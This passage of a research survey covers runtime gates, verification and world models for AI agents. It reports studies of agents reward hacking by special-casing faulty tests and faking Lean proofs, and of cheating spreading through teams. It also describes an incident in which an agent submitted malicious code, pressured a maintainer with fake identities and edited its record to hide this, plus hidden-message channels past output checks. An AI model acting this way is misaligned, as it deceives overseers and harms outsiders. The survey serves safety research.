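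Ray then repeated 389 of the episodes and compared them one by one. In 34, the attack succeeded only without the strict gate, but in five it succeeded only with the gate. Ray attributes these five to blocks that sent the agent down a different path. Chance may account for some of the five, because the number of successful attacks without a gate also fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs.

When a gate explains why it blocked a call, agents can complete some of the tasks they would otherwise fail. In customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 68.9% with a gate that gave no reasons and 70.9% with one that named the broken rule and offered a hint. The explanations also reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. In a second benchmark, the gate allowed agents only to read data. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but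 it also cut completion of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required the agent to change something.

Some task failures are unavoidable under a gate, because the agent may have no permitted way to reach its goal. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened in a simulation of medical evacuation. A scripted planner that did not know the rules about sharing patient records had to deliver a record to a medical facility as fast as possible. In 79 of 400 episodes, no permitted route existed.

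Without a gate, the planner delivered every record but broke the rules in 77% of episodes. With the gate, it never broke them and delivered 85% of the records. The gate blocked at least one call in 308 episodes, and the planner still reached a permitted outcome in 80.5% of these. The gate added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning. Language models may recover less often, because the scripted planner always read the reason for a refusal and responded sensibly.

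In a much smaller test with a language model as the planner, Kekatos and colleagues ran 12 episodes in each condition. With a planted instruction in its input, the model reached a forbidden state in six episodes without the gate and in none with it. In ordinary episodes, it did so once without the gate and never with it, yet the gate blocked an average of 4.6 calls per episode. An audit of the simulation also found three tools that could place a record somewhere without passing the relevant check. The rules were correct, but the assumption that every consequential call passes through the gate was false until the team fixed those tools.

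### When the world changes after approval

The world may change after a gate approves an action and before the action takes effect. Suppose an assistant tries to email a customer's details to Dana, and the gate approves the email because she is on the list of approved recipients. If a manager removes her from the list before the email goes out, the details go to someone who is no longer approved, even though the gate applied the rule correctly when it checked.

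Software can detect such changes by giving each record a version number that goes up whenever somebody edits it. If Dana's record was at version 17 when the gate checked it and is at version 18 when the email is about to go, the software blocks the email. It does this if she has been removed from the list, but also if somebody has only corrected her phone number. A more precise check tests the condition itself, whether Dana is on the list, at the moment the email is sent.

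Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these checks on a PostgreSQL database with sixteen kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. They had another program change the data just before the agent's action took effect. In the 1,600 trials per method where the change was harmless, a check for any change anywhere blocked every action, a version check blocked 80%, and a check of the condition itself blocked none. All three prevented every unsafe action that their rules covered.

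The final check and the action must form a single step. In trials that forced changes into the gap between them, when the software checked the condition and then wrote to the database in a separate step, 45.5% of all its decisions led to unsafe changes, the same as with no check. When a separate service granted permission, that permission could be revoked before the action, and 9.1% of decisions were unsafe. With randomly timed changes, the rates were at most 0.2% and 0.5%. Combining the check and the action is harder for an email assistant than for a database, because the approved list and the mail server may belong to different systems that cannot check and act in one step.

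A precise check protects only against the dangers its designers listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five unlisted dangers, including an approval that expired and a file that another program had just started to use. The precise check allowed all five unsafe actions, while the version check stopped the three in which the record itself had changed. Adding the missing condition did not fully protect the file. If the other program was registering its use of the file at the same moment, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. The problem disappeared only when both programs had to lock the file's record before acting.

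The version number must also come from a reliable source. When Zheng and colleagues used the number that the language model had written in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, because the models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. When the software instead recorded which version the model had read, no decisions led to unsafe changes. Sankar and colleagues' gate similarly ties each approval to one exact call in one recorded state, and the agent can use it only once.

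Zheng and colleagues also tested what agents do when an action is blocked because a change has made it unsafe. Four small models retried the same action in 48.2% of cases when the notice reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. With current data, the share fell to 26.6%. It fell to 5.2% when the notice also stated that a required condition had failed, and to 1.6% when the notice identified the condition and its current value.

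## Language-model agents among other agents and in open settings

Zheng and colleagues found that the wording of a refusal affects whether an agent retries a blocked action. When agents work in teams, much of the text each agent reads comes from the others, so a teammate's message or code can also affect its behaviour. But developers test most models one at a time. Such a test can establish bounds on an agent's behaviour in a team only if the other agents have little effect on that behaviour.

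In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured that difference in 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, which is earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their designs and analyses in writing beforehand.

### A test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents from bypassing tests or writing special code for test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. For example, if the task is to add two numbers and the faulty test expects 2 + 2 to be 5, a cheating program adds normally but returns 5 when both inputs are 2.

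Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that passing the visible tests earned the "accepted" label. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

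Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Testing one agent alone can therefore greatly understate how often agents cheat in a group. As a rough calculation, suppose each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and the record shows every cheat as accepted. The chance of at least one cheat is 1 − 0.93¹⁶, or about 69%. The expected share of cheaters in the second round is then 0.69 × 0.94 + 0.31 × 0.04, or about 66%, compared with about 27% for a team of four.

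### What happens when the system rejects a cheat

Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels, and tried reviewers and warnings. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
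| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted", and a warning in the team chat | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning in the team chat | 20% |

Rejection reduced copying but did not stop it. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid did not run a matched group that saw no cheat, so some of the 59 might have cheated anyway.

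Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than afterwards. They also had to appear in the chat to work. When an honest agent put an abort note in the record, above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without the note.

A gate that blocks bad submissions but leaves them where other agents can read them therefore prevents only part of the harm. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheating submissions from the record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

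### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether one cheater could influence a large group. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels.

On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the planted honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time.

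The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of having a cheating neighbour, because Vaid chose where to plant the first cheater but not where later ones appeared, and warnings would have reduced cheating by both an agent and its neighbours. Some agents also cheated before any neighbour had. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks was a cheat, so a single cheater does not always cause cheating to spread.

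### How far the results reach

The experiments with planted records give the strongest evidence. Only the text given to the agent differed between conditions, while the model, its settings and the problems stayed the same, so the text caused the difference in behaviour. A low rate of cheating when an agent works alone therefore does not establish a general upper limit on the rate in a team.

Seeing an accepted cheat made no difference to some models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Other models cheated much more often after seeing a single accepted cheat in the record: gpt-4.1 did so 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. The ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

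It is also unclear why agents copy cheats, because a record of an accepted cheat both implies that cheating is allowed and shows a method that works. Each seems to have some effect on its own. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating among agents that had seen no cheat, and an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised it from 4 of 60 lone agents to 12 of 60. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour.

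All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an article from The Next Web, describes an agent that found the first cheat itself. The agents were writing proofs in Lean, and one discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. The checker accepted the result, and the platform automatically added it to a shared library. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs there, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

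### Feedback from an agent's own work

An agent can also influence itself through its surroundings. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can worsen a model's conduct without any retraining. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote social media posts to increase engagement, using its earlier posts as a guide. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic. A loop can also form when a model responds to errors. For example, a banking agent that cannot pay an invoice because the balance is too low might move money from another account without asking the user.

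Pan and colleagues concluded that tests on a fixed set of questions miss these effects, because the model's answers never change what it reads next. A guarantee about a network alone also misses effects that arise when its outputs change its later inputs, as with the ACAS Xu networks.

Later experiments support the point and suggest a partial remedy, which is to give new work to a fresh agent. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

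### A security test that reached a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

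In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

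The runs also affected one another through the internet, although AISI was testing the agents independently. In public messages, one agent offered to work with other agents on the challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them.

This is weaker evidence of influence than Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that, in a similar case at OpenAI, agents were unlikely to find such messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may therefore have encouraged behaviour that had already begun. The foundation applies similar reasoning to the AISI incident.

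### Which assumptions about the test failed

The agents used internet access that AISI had given them on purpose, because human attackers have it; they did not break out of their test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It expected agents to use the connection to download tools and did not anticipate that they would use it against outsiders. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

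Two other assumptions were wrong. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its intended scope. The mistake cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also exceeded the scope in runs where they had all the information they needed. AISI had given no specific instruction against deceiving people or misusing the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

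Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a different assumption failed. The test instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An engineer can prevent this kind of failure by checking the connection. AISI, by contrast, knew about its agents' connection but misjudged what they would do with it. Preventing that kind of failure requires limits on what an agent can do through an intended connection.

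Anthropic's search for such cases shows how hard it is to check an assumption afterwards. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

### Would better information have stopped the attack?

Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting that belief should have been enough to prevent it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by resuming the task in a simulation from just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the agent's summary of its earlier work, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.

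With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. A model's correct answer about its situation is therefore poor evidence of how it will act.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

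| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
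| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but that score should reassure us less about GPT-5.5. If practical obstacles stopped a model, it might have attacked in an environment without them, and a more capable model might overcome them.

Another reason the low scores of the newer Anthropic models are hard to interpret is that these models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so they might behave worse when they see no sign of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Rates also vary greatly between tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its own simulated runs with Mythos 5.1.

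### The argument about open-ended agents

An *open-ended agent* is one whose skills, tools or situations are not fixed when engineers verify it. There is a simple argument that no proof can guarantee the safety of such an agent:

1. A proof covers a stated set of states and actions.
2. After the proof, the agent acquires new skills, gains new tools and enters new situations.
3. The proof therefore does not cover what is new.

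The first premise holds for every closed-loop guarantee described so far. The water tank's shield, for example, covers 602 states and two valve settings. But the set a guarantee covers can be very broad. The shield's theorem covers any learner, however it chooses its actions, and a sound gate covers every sequence of proposals.

For this reason, a proof may still cover an agent that learns new skills. Suppose an assistant may transfer at most $500 a day to any one recipient, and it learns to split a $600 payment into six transfers of $100. The gate adds up the transfers and blocks the sixth. The theorem already covered this sequence, even though nobody had anticipated it.

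New skills do more to weaken evidence from tests, because a test samples only what the agent could do at the time. Attack rates rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that growing capability may partly explain the rise.

A new tool is a more serious problem for a proof. If the assistant opens an account with a second payment service, it can send money that the gate never counts. The spending cap depended on every transfer passing through the gate, which is no longer true. An agent with open internet access may be able to acquire such a tool by itself, as Mythos 5 did when it created accounts under false names.

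A new situation can invalidate a proof, even if the agent and its tools stay the same, if the surroundings respond in a way that the environment model excludes. For example, water might enter the tank faster than its designers allowed for.

The argument therefore holds only for new tools and situations that violate the proof's assumptions. Engineers can keep the list of tools fixed and verify the system again before adding another. Unfamiliar situations are harder to control, and testing may not reveal them in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour of one Anthropic model emerged only during monitored use inside the company, after an initial review.

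### Limiting the interface instead

One reply to the argument is that safety can be verified without predicting an agent's skills or situations. An agent affects the world only through its interface, such as an email program or a form for submitting code. If every action has to pass through this interface, a proof about the interface applies to the agent whatever it learns.

Gating an agent's actions works when whether harm occurs depends only on what the agent sends through the interface. For example, a gate can guarantee that an agent sends no more than ten emails a day, or writes only to approved recipients. Either limit can be proved without knowing what the recipients do next.

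Many harms, however, depend on the recipients. Suppose a gate lets an agent submit code to one named project, once a day, from one account. A maintainer who reads the code carefully may reject it, one in a hurry may approve it and pass it on to thousands of users, and an automated assistant might run it without human review. Only the environment's response differs between these cases, as with the braking robot on its two floors.

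The AISI incident came close to this boundary. People stopped the attack by refusing the code. One member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attack nearly succeeded, and that its failure depended on people being vigilant.

Text can also do harm without containing any code. Anthropic describes an agent that proposed a change to the software library matplotlib and, when a maintainer rejected it, published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A rule that allows an agent to publish articles would have allowed this one, unless a judge had recognised its purpose.

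An engineer could try to include the recipients in the environment model. The most cautious model would allow them to do anything after reading a message. But then any message might lead to disaster, and an engineer could prove safety only for an agent that sends nothing. The ground robot had a milder version of this problem in the doorway, where its speed limit fell to zero because obstacles might approach at 2 m/s.

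A less conservative model could include the assumption that recipients take certain precautions, such as testing all submitted code in isolation. A company can enforce such precautions among its own staff and software, but not among the public. If the recipients are language models, the messages may also change how they behave. In Vaid's experiments, each agent had only five tools and worked in a private copy of the task, but its submissions could still lead other agents to cheat. An assumption based on how those agents behaved alone would have been false once they read the shared record. Some researchers propose modelling much more of the world for this purpose.

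Another option is to narrow the channel enough to list its possible effects. An assistant that arranges meetings could choose one of 48 half-hour slots instead of writing an email. It could still pick an inconvenient time, but it could not send malicious code or put pressure on anyone. It also could not explain a delay or answer a question, and those abilities may have been the reason for using a language model.

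In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Before resuming most of its evaluations, it restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. These measures are easier to apply in a laboratory than to an assistant whose job is to correspond with strangers.

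## The proposal to guarantee AI safety relative to a world model

A closed-loop guarantee for an AI system that advises doctors or designs molecules would need an environment model that includes the patients and the molecules. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (2024), proposes building such models. A powerful AI system could then act only if a proof or a calculated bound showed that the results would be acceptable.

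The case for the proposal rests partly on the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory of structures. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI developers still rely mainly on tests, which can find dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

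The *world model* is an environment model broad enough to describe how an AI system's outputs affect everything relevant to safety, including people if necessary. The *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. "Safety" here covers any important requirement, not only safety properties in the strict sense.

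In a simplified version of the paper's notation, the world model is a function m, and

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over what happens next

where s is the state of the world and a is the AI system's action. The specification gives each combination of a policy π (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model m a score ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The score might be the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier calculates or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

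The function returns a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known probability. If a delivery robot's chance of slipping is between 1% and 4% per trip, the set contains a distribution for each possible value, and a cautious verifier uses 4%. The ground robot's model of moving obstacles is an extreme case, since it allows any velocity up to the top speed and gives no probabilities.

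Dalrymple and colleagues grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | Standard tests |
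| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic with learned components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI in parts that people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
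| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

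Under the proposal, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at Level 8 or above. The ground robot's proof would be at Level 9, because few people could read its 30,355 steps.

The highest level of world model, Level 5, is not always the most useful, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The braking robot's program meets one such specification, since it commands full braking at any reading of 1 m or less on any floor. But no program that drives a robot towards a wall can guarantee that the robot will stop in time in every possible world, because some have icy floors. A requirement about outcomes needs a model that excludes some worlds, and each exclusion is an environment assumption.

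### From one machine's motion to wider effects

The proposal has the same logical structure as the ground robot's proof, but its world models are far more ambitious. The table compares the robot with one of the paper's eight examples, an AI system that screens orders for DNA and similar molecules.

| Part | Ground robot | Screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The robot's motion and brakes, and obstacles with a top speed | How molecular structures relate to disease |
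| Specification | The robot touches nothing while it is moving | Reject sequences that could help produce pathogens or toxins, and accept beneficial ones |
| What the verifier must show | The specification holds in every run | The risk from each accepted sequence is below a conservative limit |

The robot's world model can be written in a few lines of mathematics, but nobody has a complete account of how molecules cause disease. Another example in the paper is a system to stabilise the climate, which would need a model of how the climate and ecosystems respond to intervention.

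Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers could write the whole model by hand for systems that deal with people or economies. They suggest that AI could learn models from data or write them as programs that people can inspect. A single guarantee could combine a precise model of the machinery with a looser model of the people around it. The looser model would list many ways people might behave, and the verifier would have to check them all. A longer list makes the guarantee more reliable but rules out more actions.

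The AI system can remain uninterpretable, like the learner behind a shield. It can also write the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that was very hard to find.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, planned to test these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) described a plan to use advanced AI to help build a "gatekeeper", a system that would model the consequences of an AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. The programme was to end with a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain.

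The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributed the change to the speed of AI progress. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and verification. Ammann also judges that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely.

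ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, puts the total budget at £59 million and gives a further reason for the programme's change of direction. The original demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that the most dangerous systems might not become openly available, which ARIA now considers false. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he has lowered his estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe to 5% and turned to a different approach to alignment.

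By mid-2026, the programme had produced theory, tools and preparatory studies. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for verified AI. Neither the web page nor Ammann's plan reports a working gatekeeper, and Ammann writes that the programme still has to deliver "credible proof points" before it ends in late 2027.

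The best demonstration that Ammann cites is an older programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems with formally verified software, including a helicopter that can carry people, and the verified components withstood the attacks. This is strong evidence that proofs can protect software from attack, but weaker evidence for the larger proposal, because such a proof mostly has to model the software itself. Proving that an AI agent does no damage to other people's software is harder. An ordinary-looking request might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database, so the world model would have to describe that database, including its bugs.

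ARIA's reasons for the change concern the pace of AI and international politics, and are not evidence that the original idea fails. But the change postponed the experiments that would have tested the idea in the physical world.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics argue that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. To guarantee that a DNA synthesiser never produces a dangerous virus, they say, one would have to predict what a new virus would do by simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

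A simulation also needs a starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of about one millionth of a human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would fill a billion 1.4-terabyte disks, and the rest of the body would still need to be measured.

Supporters of the proposal reply that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that puts a machine's temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true figure is 20 or 45, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. This is the idea behind a conservative abstraction. For the virus, they suggest checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, we know the virus cannot infect anyone without having to simulate a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

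This reply shows that the critics ask for more detail than a proof requires. The rule still depends on difficult predictions about how proteins interact, though, and it covers only one kind of harm. A sequence that makes bacteria produce a toxin could pass the test, because the toxin causes harm without any virus entering a cell. A conservative model has to include every route to harm, and biologists may not know them all.

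A simpler reply avoids most of the biology. A board of experts could list the sequences they consider safe, and the synthesiser would make only those. Engineers would then need to prove only that the machine follows the list and that nobody can tamper with it. That seems achievable, but the proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe, and researchers would have to wait for approval before making anything new.

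Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a hostile AI could reliably carry out a complicated plan only if the world were predictable enough for the plan to work. They infer that people could then build sufficiently accurate world models too. But the AI has to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every harmful plan the AI might choose. The argument also does not apply to accidents, which require no prediction.

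Supporters themselves consider the approach unsuitable for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Energy grids and supply chains are better candidates, because much of the necessary science already exists.

### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software testing tool, makes a more basic objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Developers who prove a system safe relative to a world model must still show that the model matches the world. He thinks the proof moves the problem without solving it, and that developers would do better to study the possible threats directly.

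Jackson and Zave's account of requirements supports the first part of this objection, because a proof relies on its assumptions about the environment without establishing them. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then examine and dispute them.

A good study of threats can list assumptions too, but a proof shows whether they are sufficient for the conclusion. If an engineer forgets to assume a limit on the speed of obstacles, the ground robot's proof fails, but readers might still accept a written argument with the same gap.

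The paper also gives a simple way to carry doubt about the model into the conclusion. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps in the model. Suppose also that the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If an agent acts once a minute and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, the formula guarantees a probability of about 99.9% over a day (1,440 steps), but only about 59% over a year (525,600 steps).

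Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. This makes each proof easier, but 365 daily approvals still give about 59% for the year unless somebody corrects errors in the model along the way. They also recommend a runtime monitor and a backup controller, as in the Simplex architecture.

Engineers have to get ε from evidence, because the formula does not supply it. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in a million steps, they would need about three million steps without an error, under conditions like those in which the agent will operate. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the kind of testing it was meant to improve on. This supports Hatfield-Dodds, but a proof still reduces what needs testing, because engineers can measure the floor's grip and the speed of obstacles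 without trying every combination of the two.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools to analyse. This objection would be decisive if the proposal required a proof about the network's internal workings, but the proposal is to verify each output before it takes effect.

Even when its outputs are checked, an untrusted system could hide a message in its choice among several acceptable answers. Supporters suggest also requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of information, compared with up to 5.6 bits for a choice among 48 meeting times. Few practical problems have only one acceptable answer, so a looser limit on the number of choices would often be more realistic.

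### Checking a learned model against reality

A world model that was accurate when engineers approved it may later become inaccurate. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, therefore proposes that verification continue for as long as the agent operates. The agent would learn a simplified model of its surroundings, and a verifier would repeatedly estimate how far the model's predictions are from what happens.

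One of Delgrange's examples is a robot that delivers packages in a busy warehouse. It has trained mainly in the central corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklift trucks that use it. A verifier that tracks where the data came from would mark the route as uncertified. If traffic in the main corridor changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject risky changes to the robot's behaviour or have the robot collect more data.

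Delgrange builds on a method called *safe policy improvement*. It keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. Suppose the robot's current route has a 3% risk of collision. The data for a new route fit three models, which put its risk at 1%, 2% and 6%. The robot keeps its current route because the new one would be riskier if the third model were right. More data might rule that model out.

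When the world is entirely new, a language model would write a world model for it as a program. A verifier would check the program and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise it. If a corridor was blocked, for instance, the robot could get a new model and a new plan without retraining.

This approach deals directly with outdated models, which a single proof cannot do. It works best when the agent can detect that it lacks data, as the warehouse robot can with the shortcut it has rarely used. But if forklifts began to use the main corridor at night, a verifier that did not account for the time of day would treat the corridor as well tested because of the robot's daytime data, and the change might go unnoticed until a near miss or a collision.

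Delgrange's paper is a research agenda that existing methods only partly cover. Delgrange acknowledges that safe policy improvement needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to general environments, and that current estimates of a model's error often assume the data will not change.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out verified safety for general AI, however good the world model is. Their arguments often begin with Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

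No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever issues a forbidden command. Suppose one could. For any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M with its outputs switched off and then issues the forbidden command. The new program issues the command if and only if M finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

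Particular programs can still be proved safe under the theorem. For example, a program that only outputs "brake" never outputs "accelerate". A verifier that approves only programs for which it has a valid safety proof will never approve an unsafe program, although it will reject some safe ones. Designers can work within this limit by writing programs that are easy to verify, much as engineers prove particular robots safe even though reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable in general.

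Another way to avoid the difficulty is to use a gate that blocks every forbidden transfer. The spending cap then holds even if there is no way to find out whether the agent will ever propose one.

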